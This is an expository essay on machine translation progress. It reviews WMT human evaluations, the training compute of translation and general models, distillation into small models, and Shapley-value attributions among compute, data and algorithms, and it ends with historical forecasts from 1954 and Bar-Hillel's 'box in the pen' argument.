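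Some of these victories over human translators deserve little weight. In Maasai, Gemini scored 9.8 and the human translation 9.6, but these scores reflect the annotation more than the quality of either translation. Agreement between annotators was also low in some major languages, with a correlation of only 0.23 for Chinese. The human translations came from several agencies, and Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues note that they had not gone through the checks a sworn or published translation would receive.

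The scoring may also undervalue good style, because annotators deduct for errors but give no credit for elegant phrasing. One researcher re-annotated 40 of the Serbian documents and also marked passages that were especially idiomatic. Gemini still made fewer errors than the human translator, but the human translation had slightly more idiomatic wording (4.2% of its words, compared with about 3.5% of Gemini's).

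### Human translators in the 2026 evaluation

For the 2026 conference, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to correct machine output instead of translating from scratch, so the evaluation included both kinds of translation. *In the Blind* recalculated the average human scores for 44 systems in 16 language pairs, six of which had human translations.

In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) ranked the entries before the human scores came out. They prompted a small general model, GPT-4.1 mini, to look separately for errors in fluency, accuracy and consistency. Their ranking and the one based on human scores place the human translators differently.

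| Translation | Annotators, averaged by passage | Annotators, averaged by document | GPT-4.1 mini, mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 1st | 1st | 13.3 |
| Post-edited | 8th | 2nd | 1.3 |

Kim and colleagues suggested two explanations for their result. Post-edited text might be more polished, or the automatic judge might give higher scores to translations that stay close to the source's structure and lower scores to a human translator's freer choices. The human scores support the second explanation. GPT-4.1 mini also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a mean rank of 10.5, although annotators placed it among the six strongest entries. The human translation's mid-table rank is therefore poor evidence that machines had overtaken human translators.

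The human lead in 2026 is less certain than the first-place ranking suggests, because annotators scored different systems on different documents. *In the Blind* compares humans and machines more fairly, on identical passages, but only for its own machine translations, which a program selected from the output of seven models. These scored 78.0, while human translations from scratch scored 83.7. The gap was 14.3 points on speech and 3.6 on everything else.

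Machines were at a disadvantage on speech because annotators compared each translation with the original video, while WMT supplied the systems with a speech-recognition transcript that contained errors. The selection program had also kept many poor translations from smaller models. *In the Blind* roughly estimates that translations from frontier models alone would have averaged about 5 points higher. The best machines were therefore probably close to professional translators on written text in these languages, and further behind on speech.

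### What the extra training compute bought

Few developers of leading models publish their training compute, but when they disclose the size of the model and its training text, compute can be estimated at six operations per weight per token. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, only those "active" weights count.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google, one English–French network, 2016 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | Published estimate |
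| Transformer, big, 2017 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | Published estimate |
| PaLM, 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion weights, 780 billion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 37 billion active weights, 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Qwen 3 14B, 2025 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 14.8 billion weights, 36 trillion tokens |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate |

PaLM used about 18,000 times as much compute as Google's 2016 network, yet David Vilar and other Google researchers found in 2022 that it translated less well than the best dedicated systems. For translation alone, this was an extremely inefficient use of compute. But PaLM could also answer questions and write code, so nobody had to justify using that much compute by its translations.

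Very little of that compute went into translated text. If each of PaLM's 30 million sentence pairs had about 60 tokens, they came to 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the training data. Processing them would have taken about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is still around 40 times the compute used to train the 2016 network, because every token passed through a much larger model.

The 2025 results include two systems with similar training compute, Algharb, which is a translation system built on Qwen 3 14B, and DeepSeek-V3, which is a general model. Annotators scored both in eleven language pairs. Algharb was clearly better in five, including English to Chinese (88.4 against 85.0) and English to Japanese (85.7 against 79.3). DeepSeek-V3 was clearly better in four, including English to Czech (85.1 against 76.7), and the other two showed no clear difference. Specialised training thus brought large gains in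 some languages, but in others it did not make up for what the general model had learned.

Another comparison uses models from the same developer and generation. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on its translation models, also tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 4, from about 2 billion to 31 billion active weights. Language models scored the translations from 0 to 100.

| Gemma 4 model | Common languages, to and from English | 64 lower-resource languages, to and from English |
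|---|---|---|
| E2B | 84.9 | 59.1 |
| E4B | 88.3 | 68.4 |
| 26B, with 4 billion active weights | 92.6 | 81.7 |
| 31B | 93.2 | 85.8 |

The largest model scored 8 points more than the smallest in the common languages and 27 points more in the others. Part of the difference between these gains is again due to a ceiling effect. For a language such as German, though, models of modest size had already achieved most of the improvement that came with a bigger model. The extra compute of frontier models probably improves translation more for rare languages, difficult documents and unusual instructions than for ordinary text.

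### Small specialised models and their teachers

Hy-MT3 suggests that translation does not need frontier compute. Its largest version has 30 billion weights but uses only 3 billion for each token. The table gives average scores over four groups of tests. TransRubric and GEMBA are ways of prompting language models to grade translations.

| Model | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3, 1.8 billion weights | 75.1 | 71.7 |
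| Hy-MT3, 7 billion weights | 86.1 | 80.4 |
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion weights | 88.5 | 81.9 |
| Tower+, 72 billion weights | 54.0 | 53.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | 71.1 | 69.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, without reasoning | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning | 92.1 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 91.8 | 83.3 |

The largest Hy-MT3 scores slightly above a flagship general model that answers without reasoning, and within 1 to 4 points of the leading models with reasoning. Tower+, an earlier translation model, supports far fewer languages, which accounts for much of its low average. Hy-MT3 also scores much higher than its predecessor at the same sizes. The score of the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 67.1 to 86.1, largely because Tencent extended coverage from 38 languages to 102.

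All these grades are automatic, and small translation models have tended to do better in automatic evaluation than in human evaluation. In 2025, Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, with 7 billion parameters, ranked first on WMT's automatic metrics in all but one language pair. Human annotators usually ranked it lower, and Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues suspect this was because Tencent had used similar metrics as the reward in training.

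TranslateGemma, which Google released in January 2026, fared worse. Google had trained it using a version of the learned metric MetricX as a reward, and on the WMT26 documents MetricX gave its translations better average scores than those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But among the translations that *In the Blind* selected, annotators gave those from TranslateGemma 54.1, those from Tencent's older HY-MT1.5 52.8, and those from Gemini 80.9.

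These three figures come from different documents. On identical passages, the selected output of TranslateGemma and the other small open models scored 14 to 17 points below the six strongest entries. This gap probably exaggerates their weakness, because the program that chose the passages relied on MetricX and so tended to pick ones with inflated MetricX scores. The gap is still too large to dismiss, and the scores for Hy-MT3 need a similar check by human annotators.

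Small models also depend on larger ones. Google trained TranslateGemma partly on translations that Gemini had produced. WMT limits one of its tracks to models under 20 billion weights, but allows teams to use larger models during training. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, describe this dependence in unusual detail for a model from the company Cohere, which has 218 billion weights and uses 25 billion per token:

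1. For each language, the strongest available model translates difficult texts. A judge model discards the poor translations, and Cohere's model trains on the rest.
2. Cohere's model then translates further texts itself, and a judge model marks the errors.
3. Another model corrects the errors, and the two repeat this up to ten times.
4. Cohere's model trains on each pair of flawed and corrected translations, so that it becomes more likely to produce the corrected one.

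Cohere used human translations only in the first, general stage of training. On the WMT25 texts, its model's automatic score rose from 71.3 after that stage to 76.2 with the synthetic translations and 80.1 with the corrected pairs. Reinforcement learning, with a language model grading the output, brought no improvement on average and worsened translation in a few low-resource languages because the grading model was weak in them.

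The overall gain depends on the metric. Cohere's finished model scored 7 points above its general starting model on GEMBA, but 0.4 points below it on another test that used xCOMET, a metric tuned on human ratings. Cohere had used GEMBA to choose its training data, so the 7-point gain may be partly an artefact of that choice.

A small translation model thus takes little compute to run, but it can take a lot to develop. Algharb's base model took about 20,000 times as much compute to train as Google's 2016 network, before any specialised training. Models that learn from a stronger teacher also benefit from the compute used to train the teacher. Their success shows that developers can compress translation ability into a small model once a large one has it. It is much weaker evidence that developers could have reached the same quality without the large model.

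### Compute spent while translating

Developers can also use more compute on each translation without retraining the model. Many general models can do this by writing out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Hy-MT3* gives scores for the same models with and without this step, which isolates the effect of compute used during translation.

| Model | TransRubric, without → with reasoning | GEMBA, without → with reasoning |
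|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.3 → 94.1 | 79.0 → 82.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 86.0 → 92.1 | 81.5 → 82.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 88.0 → 91.5 | 81.1 → 82.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.9 → 84.8 | 75.7 → 77.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60.0 → 61.6 | 61.6 → 63.1 |

Reasoning raised every score, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the judge. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is one of the two models TransRubric uses, so its first place on that measure is suspect. Scores on GEMBA, which used a different model, rose by only 1 to 4 points.

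Reasoning may also have helped Gemini 2.5 Pro win in 2025. It produced 16.4 million tokens for the WMT test, while GPT-4.1 produced 3.5 million for the same texts. The organizers paid $251 for Gemini's translations and $32 for GPT-4.1's. They could not tell how much of Gemini's lead came from the extra computation.

A team at the University of Amsterdam went much further in 2026. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, trained no model of their own and relied on two general ones, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For every document, their method works as follows:

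1. Each model translates the text, then receives its latest version back seven times with a request to improve it. This gives eight candidates per model.
2. Gemini 3.5 Flash compares every two candidates from the same model and picks the better one. It does so twice, with the order reversed, because language models tend to favour a particular position.
3. A candidate gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat. The highest total decides the winner for each model.
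4. The two winners also face the other model's candidates, and the one with the higher combined total becomes the final translation.

This takes 158 model calls, 16 for translations and 142 for comparisons, where an ordinary user would make one. Comparing all 16 candidates with one another would have taken 240 comparisons.

The method can work only if the judge recognises a better translation. Wu, Troshin and colleagues tested this on sets of eight translations that annotators had scored at WMT in 2025. For Russian, Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the annotators' favourite 36% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance and at most 17.5% for the standard metrics. For Chinese, it did so only 20% of the time, and one standard metric reached 18%. Agreement between annotators was low for Chinese, which limits how well any judge could do.

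In the 2026 human evaluation, the Amsterdam entry was among the six strongest. On the passages that *In the Blind* compared, it averaged about 81 points, against 80 for GPT-5.5 and 83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using 158 calls, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash together roughly matched the newer GPT-5.5, but not the best single model. How much the repeated attempts contributed is uncertain, because the comparison has no scores for a single translation by either GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

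## Dividing the credit among compute, data and algorithms

The general models of 2022–2026 combined far more compute and text than earlier systems with new training methods, so their success alone does not show which input mattered most. The earlier cases separate the inputs better, though none does so completely. In the table, "nearly fixed" means an input hardly changed within a case.

| Case | Hardware | Data | Ideas | Result | What it isolates |
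|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries and rules, 1954–1990 | About a millionfold more computation | Larger dictionaries | Nearly fixed | Rough translations of general text, good ones only in narrow subjects | Faster machines without a method that learns |
| IBM, around 1990 | About 100,000 times faster than in 1950 | Millions of sentence pairs from Hansard | Learning from translations | Competitive with commercial programs by 1994 | In part, how long an idea waited for machines |
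| Google, 2005–2013 | More than 1,000 processors | Up to 2 trillion words | Simpler than before | Best scores, then a plateau | Text and memory together |
| Neural translation, 1997 and 2013–2016 | About 25,000 times faster training per machine | From thousands of sentence pairs to millions | Basic plan nearly fixed, with later additions | From toy sentences to a lead over phrase-based systems | Mostly computing power |
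| Transformer, 2017 | GPUs about three times as fast as in 2014 | Nearly fixed | New design | Equal or better scores, usually for much less compute | Ideas |
| Languages with much and little text | Nearly fixed | Up to 60,000-fold differences | Nearly fixed | 0.88 out of 1 for German, 0.29 for Fijian | Data |
| General models, 2022–2026 | At least 18,000 times the training compute of 2016 | Up to trillions of tokens, few of them translations | General training, then instructions and reasoning | Close to professional translators in some languages | Compute spent mainly for other purposes |

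In every case, a method improved translation only once there was enough computing power and text for it to work well. Adding more of either also did little for methods that could not use it. Rule-based programs gained little from a millionfold increase in computation, and Google's n-gram models gained less and less from each additional trillion words.

The delay between an idea and its success varied greatly. About forty years passed between Weaver's memorandum and IBM's pilot, and nineteen between the neural networks of 1997 and their win at WMT. The Transformer took over within about a year because its inventors had designed it for chips that other teams already owned. The delay depended on how far an idea's computing requirements exceeded the hardware of the day, so it is a poor guide to the quality of the idea.

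Gains from scaling up were also more predictable than gains from redesign. Google's system improved steadily with extra text, but each improvement required twice as much text as the last. Attention added 9 BLEU points at once on the same GPU and the same text, a gain nobody could have predicted from a trend line.

The seven cases are a biased sample, however, because six of them are successes. They leave out ideas such as syntax-based translation, which, according to Koehn and Knowles, did better than phrase-based translation for language pairs such as Chinese–English and German–English. Google's statistical system still stayed phrase-based until neural networks replaced it. Leaving out such cases makes it seem that every good idea succeeds once the hardware is available.

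### Why the shares do not add up

Dividing the improvement into shares, such as 50% for compute, 30% for data and 20% for ideas, would make sense only if each input contributed the same amount whatever the level of the others. In Koehn and Knowles's English-to-Spanish experiment, switching from the phrase-based to the neural method lost 14.8 BLEU points with 0.4 million words of parallel text and gained 2.5 points with 386 million, so the neural method's contribution depended on the amount of data.

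The share of credit each input receives also depends on how progress is measured. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, pointed out that machine translation seemed to be slowing in percentage accuracy. But a one-point gain arguably adds more usefulness to a system that is 90% accurate than to one that is 30% accurate. An input that contributed mainly to the later gains would then receive a larger share of the credit if progress were measured by usefulness instead of percentage points.

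### Averaging over every order

To get from an old system to a new one, we can replace one input at a time and record how much the score changes at each step. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) explains that the credit each input receives depends on when we replace it. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the average of an input's contributions over every possible order (two orders for two inputs, six for three).

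Koehn and Knowles's experiment provides the four scores needed to divide the credit between data and algorithms. The old system is phrase-based, trained on 0.4 million words, and scores 16.4. The new one is neural, trained on 386 million words, and scores 31.1, so the gain to divide is 14.7 points.

| Order | Contribution of the method | Contribution of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Method first, then data | 1.6 − 16.4 = −14.8 | 31.1 − 1.6 = +29.5 |
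| Data first, then method | 31.1 − 28.6 = +2.5 | 28.6 − 16.4 = +12.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −6.15 | +20.85 |

The two averages add up to 14.7, as they always must. But data receives 142% of the credit and the method minus 42%. (Koehn and Knowles give the phrase-based score on the full corpus as 28.4 in their text and 28.6 in their chart, which changes the averages by only 0.1.)

The answer changes if we start from a larger corpus. Khayrallah and Koehn reprinted the scores for all eleven corpus sizes, so we can repeat the calculation with the same final system each time.

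| Starting corpus (millions of words) | Phrase-based and neural scores at the start | Points to divide | Credit to data | Credit to method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16.4 and 1.6 | 14.7 | 142% | −42% |
| 3 | 21.2 and 14.7 | 9.9 | 120% | −20% |
| 24 | 24.7 and 25.7 | 6.4 | 73% | 27% |
| 193 | 27.8 and 30.3 | 3.3 | 24% | 76% |

Correct calculations can assign the neural method very different credit for the same system, depending on the starting point. The method accounts for most of the improvement over a phrase-based system trained on half the text, but it appears to reduce translation quality when the calculation starts from a tiny corpus.

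The negative shares arise because the calculation assumes that a team uses the neural method even where it is worse. A real team would have kept its phrase-based system until it had enough text for the neural method to do better. If the team can choose the better method at every stage, the neural method adds nothing with 0.4 million words and 2.5 points with 386 million. Its average contribution is then 1.25 points, or 9% of the total, and data accounts for the other 91%.

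Even that leaves out compute, since Koehn and Knowles trained everything on modern machines. If older machines could run the phrase-based system on the full corpus but could not train the neural one, the last 2.5 points require the new method, the large corpus and the new machines together. Whichever of the three is added last is then credited with all 2.5 points. Each is last in two of the six possible orders, so averaged over all orders each gets a third, or 0.83 points. Data is also credited with the 12.2 points it adds in any order.

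The equal split is only an accounting rule. The neural system would have lost all 2.5 points without the new machines, not just the 0.83 credited to them, and it would also have lost all 2.5 without the new method. A Shapley share therefore does not measure how much would be lost without better chips, which a forecaster needs to know to predict what happens if chips stop improving.

### Estimates from other fields

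Grace surveyed six areas of computing, including chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers, and physics simulations. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware, so algorithms would account for between a third and a half of the combined progress. Chess programs had improved by about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and the noisy evidence was consistent with hardware causing about half of that improvement.

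Grace warned that such figures are probably optimistic, because people publish data on problems where progress was fast and easy to measure. The survey is also nearly useless for translation. Its only translation data compare the same teams' BLEU scores in the NIST evaluations of 2008 and 2009. Most teams improved, but the comparison doesn't separate gains due to software from gains due to hardware or training data.

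For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to the published results of more than a hundred networks, then used Shapley values to divide the credit for the improvement from one network to another among algorithms, compute and data. The share for algorithms ranged from 25% to 71%, depending on the pair of networks. From AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, two networks trained on the same number of images, algorithms accounted for 71% and compute for 29%. From ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later network trained on many more images, algorithms accounted for 25%, compute for 50% and data for 25%.

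In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, comparing how well they predicted standard test texts. The compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 would be equivalent to increasing compute about 22,000-fold. Physical compute budgets grew about a millionfold over the same years.

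Their Shapley values give 60% to 95% of the performance gains to scaling, which includes both larger models and more text.

| Comparison | Larger models | More text | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 13% | 47% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to Transformer (2018) | 41% | 26% | 33% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 (2021) | 57% | 36% | 7% |

The halving time is very uncertain for several reasons. Ho and colleagues never observed a 22,000-fold saving directly. Their model assumes that algorithms improve at a steady rate at every scale, and it cannot distinguish the effect of better text from that of better use of the same text. Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, later acknowledged in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the model assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at a given date. If the laboratories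 with the most compute also have the best methods, the model can attribute gains to the wrong input. The essay gives a central estimate of 3-fold for the annual saving, with a revised interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

### Fast algorithmic progress and a dominant role for compute

A halving every eight months can coexist with a 7% share for algorithms, partly because the share also depends on how fast compute budgets grow. If algorithms double the value of each unit of compute every year and budgets stay flat, algorithms get all the credit. If budgets quadruple every year, algorithms get one doubling out of three, even though they are improving just as fast. On a logarithmic scale, Ho and colleagues' figures give algorithms about 42% of the credit and compute about 58%.

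The two findings also measure different things. A halving time describes how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls, whereas a share of recent gains describes how much a given factor contributed to the best models' improvement. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured both on the same data. They collected the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how a model's score depended on its training compute, its release date and the company that built it. The effect of release date captures progress that the whole field shared, and the effect of the company is the "secret sauce".

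The table divides two changes among these factors. The first is from the best model of the earliest period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, to the best model of the latest period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second is from an early model that scored just over 15% to the smallest later model that did so. Changes are measured in log-odds, or ln(p/(1 − p)) for a score p. The small discrepancy in the total is due to rounding.

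| Source of the change | Best model, 30% to 85% | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Everything specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Among the best models, training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, which would have been enough to produce the entire improvement. Shared progress was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. At the 15% level, the compute needed fell 50-fold, with shared progress and company advantages compensating about equally for the reduction. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. Algorithms therefore reduced the compute needed for modest ability very quickly, while the leading developers spent their money on more compute.

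The 5,000-fold figure may be too high. It relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for the largest known training run of any model. If GPT-4.5 used no more than that run, the increase was at most about 630-fold, and compute contributed about 2.2 instead of 2.9, still three times the contribution of shared progress. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that had outside compute estimates, and compute remained the main source of growth at the top.

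The study excludes reasoning models because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute those models use while answering. This leaves out one of the largest recent changes in method. Compute explains much less of the variation among ordinary models. Across all 809 models, it accounts for 32% of the variation, and 47% remains unexplained by compute, date or company.

The five networks that reached 34.8 BLEU on English–French in 2014 took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and the big Transformer scored 6 or 7 points more in 2017 with about half as much compute. The Transformer had three times as many sentence pairs, but most of the improvement over those three years must have come from better algorithms. PaLM used 18,000 times as much compute as Google's 2016 network and still translated less well than the best dedicated systems. Later general models did better, but they also had better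 data and training methods, so the extra compute cannot explain all of that improvement.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that seventy years of AI research show the advantage of general methods that use growing computation. In his account, researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and methods based on search and learning overtook these programs. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

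Translation fits this pattern well. Statistical methods replaced linguists' rules, and neural networks later removed the need for phrase tables and word alignments. METEO is a partial exception, since its hand-written rules translated weather forecasts for decades, but it succeeded because forecasts use only a small part of the language.

Sutton's lesson is about which ideas succeed. It does not imply that ideas are unimportant, although people sometimes use it that way. People invented attention, the Transformer and the method of learning from translations. Sutton's account also offers little to speakers of Fijian or Guarani, whose languages mainly lack text.

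### Whether the progress is really in the data

Some researchers think the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that few changes to the algorithms themselves have had a large effect in recent years, and that better training data has had a much larger effect than most of them. The billions of dollars spent on expert-written examples and other training material support this view.

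*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides the best direct evidence. Patel and Han chose one published model design and one public collection of text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small language models on every combination. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and switching from the oldest design to the newest was worth a 3.7-fold increase. The separate effects of data and design, added together, accounted for 88% of the variation in test scores.

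The shares appear to add up in that case, but only for scores. If the two compute savings were independent, using the newest text and the newest design together should cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 × 3.7 = 44. Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate savings would have overstated the total by a factor of three, even in this unusually tidy experiment.

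The experiment included only Transformers, so it leaves out the largest design change in the record. Its scores also came mostly from multiple-choice questions in English, and training on carefully selected text raises scores on such questions. Patel and Han themselves think that better designs mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, an effect that can't be seen in small models.

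Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found the opposite in "speedruns", contests to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Changes to the model's design appeared to contribute most, but the contest rules fix the training text, so better data could not contribute.

Part of this disagreement is about whether to classify an advance as compute, data or algorithms. Back-translation produces training text, but about two-thirds of its gain over real pairs alone came from a better way of generating that text. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger "teacher" model, is even harder to classify. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. This is a thirtyfold saving only if one ignores the compute used to train the teacher. Ignoring that compute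 also makes the small translation models that learn from Gemini look more efficient than they are.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, roughly breaks down the fall in the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 seven years later, or about 600-fold. He suggests 6-fold for cheaper hardware, 5-fold for better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold for software tuned to the hardware and 8-fold for better data. These factors are guesses chosen to be plausible, and Byrnes says he is no expert on training. But they show that a fall this large doesn't require one enormous cause, because smaller gains multiply.

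Byrnes also warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of chip capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring the share back to 60%, making the system 1.5 times as efficient. The company's compute figures already include this gain, because they are based on the new chips working as well as the old ones did. Multiplying the growth in compute by 1.5 would therefore count the engineers' work twice.

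### Whether ideas set the slope

Another view is that the most important ideas change how much a developer gains from each increase in compute. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) calls hardware and algorithms complements. Three improvements that worked at any scale reduced the compute needed 3.5-fold in small experiments by Josephson's team, whereas published estimates of the Transformer's savings at large scale range from 10-fold to 50-fold.

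If this is right, the usual division of credit misleads in both directions. Some measured algorithmic progress is growth in compute budgets, because an old idea yields more in larger training runs. Some of the credit for compute also belongs to the idea, without which the extra compute would have achieved less. Gundlach and colleagues show how far this can distort a growth rate, using a series of ever larger Transformers that all share the same algorithm, including one later refinement. The series appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when measured against an LSTM, but nothing after an initial twofold gain when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

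There is little evidence that the Transformer has a steeper slope, and Bansal and colleagues found almost no difference in slope in translation. The shift from phrase-based to neural translation is a clearer example of a steeper slope. Over the last four doublings of Koehn and Knowles's corpus, the neural system gained 5.4 points and the phrase-based system gained 3.9.

### The missing experiment

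Researchers could settle more of this by training models with every combination of old and new methods, amounts of text and amounts of compute. Grace suggested part of this in 2013, by running historical algorithms on modern hardware. Researchers in other fields have done so. Ho and colleagues describe a test in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran early-2000s solvers for logic problems on 2019 computers, and 2019 solvers on 1999 computers. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of software progress were worth about as much as two decades of hardware progress.

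Machine learning experiments have only partly separated the effects of compute, data and algorithms. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy retrained a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Modern training techniques cut its errors by 60% without making it larger. But Erdil and Besiroglu note that a miniature Transformer with the same compute as the 1989 network did badly. In translation, Koehn and Knowles varied the method and the text but not the compute. Patel and Han varied all three, but only for general language models and only back to 2019.

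A translation grid could use French and English, because IBM's corpus and the later WMT data both cover that pair. It might compare four methods: phrase-based translation, a simple recurrent network from 1997, an LSTM with attention, and a Transformer. Each would train on 40,000, 2.2 million and 36 million sentence pairs, with budgets of 10¹⁴ (roughly what Candide used), 10¹⁷ and 10²⁰ FLOP.

The twelve of the 36 combinations that need the most compute would take 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in total. Even a hundred trial runs of each would take about 4% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Some combinations could not be run as planned, since a phrase-based system cannot use 10²⁰ FLOP, but that would itself be a result. Rule-based translation would have to stay out of the grid because its main input was linguists' time.

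If the Transformer needed the same fraction of the LSTM's compute to match its translation quality at every budget, the contributions of architecture and compute would be independent, and multiplying them would be valid. If the Transformer's advantage appeared only at 10²⁰ FLOP, much of the credit would belong to architecture and compute jointly. Testing this would require human judges, rather than BLEU, to score the translations.

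The hardest decision would be how well to tune the old methods. Sennrich and Zhang made neural translation work on small corpora by using better settings, and Chen and colleagues got a recurrent network to match the Transformer by adding newer techniques. If the researchers apply everything learned since 1997 about training to the 1997 network, they will underestimate algorithmic progress, but if they use only the settings of 1997, they may mistake poor tuning for a poor design.

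## Forecasts of machine translation compared with what happened

Until somebody runs that experiment, past forecasts offer another check, because a forecaster cannot fit an explanation to the outcome as a historian can. People have made dated predictions about machine translation since 1954, some of them based on hardware.

### The promise of 1954

At the Georgetown–IBM demonstration, Leon Dostert, who led Georgetown's side of the project, predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" computers might well convert meaning between several languages in important fields. *Electronic Translation* (1954), a report in the Journal of the Franklin Institute, adds his estimate that scientific and technical literature might need 100 rules, compared with the six used in the demonstration. Dostert was more careful than his reputation suggests, since he said that nobody could yet put a Russian book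 into the machine and get an English one out, and he expected each technical field to need its own dictionary at first.

On the same day, IBM's Cuthbert Hurd promised a computer designed for translation within three to five years, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Hutchins (1994), *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954*. This forecast was nearly right, since the Air Force's Mark I began translating *Pravda* in June 1959. The linguistic half of the plan failed, and by 1963 King and Chang had found no set of grammatical rules small enough to program.

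In 1964, the Air Force put Mark II into full operation and got rough translations that readers could partly understand. If those translations were good enough to fulfill Dostert's forecast, it came true that year. Otherwise, the first success was METEO in 1977, which covered one subject and one language pair.

One newspaper also reported that the machine would eventually handle "She taxied her plane on the apron" by working out from the context what "taxied" and "apron" meant. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, notes that nobody knows whether Dostert said this. The best-known pessimistic forecast was based on the problem of choosing meanings from context.

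### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel organized the first conference on machine translation in 1952. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he called such translation a dream that would not come true in the foreseeable future. In his example, a boy named John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" could mean a writing instrument or a playpen, and most other languages have different words for the two.

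The argument has four steps:

1. Readers choose the playpen because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen.
2. The surrounding words do not supply this knowledge. Weaver had suggested that a program could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough of its neighbours, but Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already understands them. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, yet "pen" means different things.
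3. Giving a machine the knowledge would require a universal encyclopedia, which he considered "utterly chimerical". People know an unlimited number of facts, because someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences.
4. Such sentences may be rare, but as long as they occur at all, a human has to check the output.

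He also warned against extrapolating from partial success. He thought that even if a program cut the possible versions of a twenty-word sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, the rest of the job would take many times as much effort.

Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) went further in *The Future of Machine Translation*, writing that despite all the progress in hardware, machine output would "never approach that of qualified human translators". He used a small calculation to explain why greater speed would help little. In his example, a page costs £2 to translate by either method, and 100 scientists, whose time costs £1 an hour, then read it. They need 6 minutes each for the human version and 12 for the machine's, so the total cost is £12 for the human version and £22 for the machine's. A faster computer that halved the price of translating would reduce the second figure only to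 £21.

General language models now translate "pen" in this passage correctly, for example as *parc* in French. The passage is a poor test today because it is famous and the models' training text surely contains discussions of it. But the models also correctly translate newly written sentences of the same kind, so memorization cannot fully explain their success.

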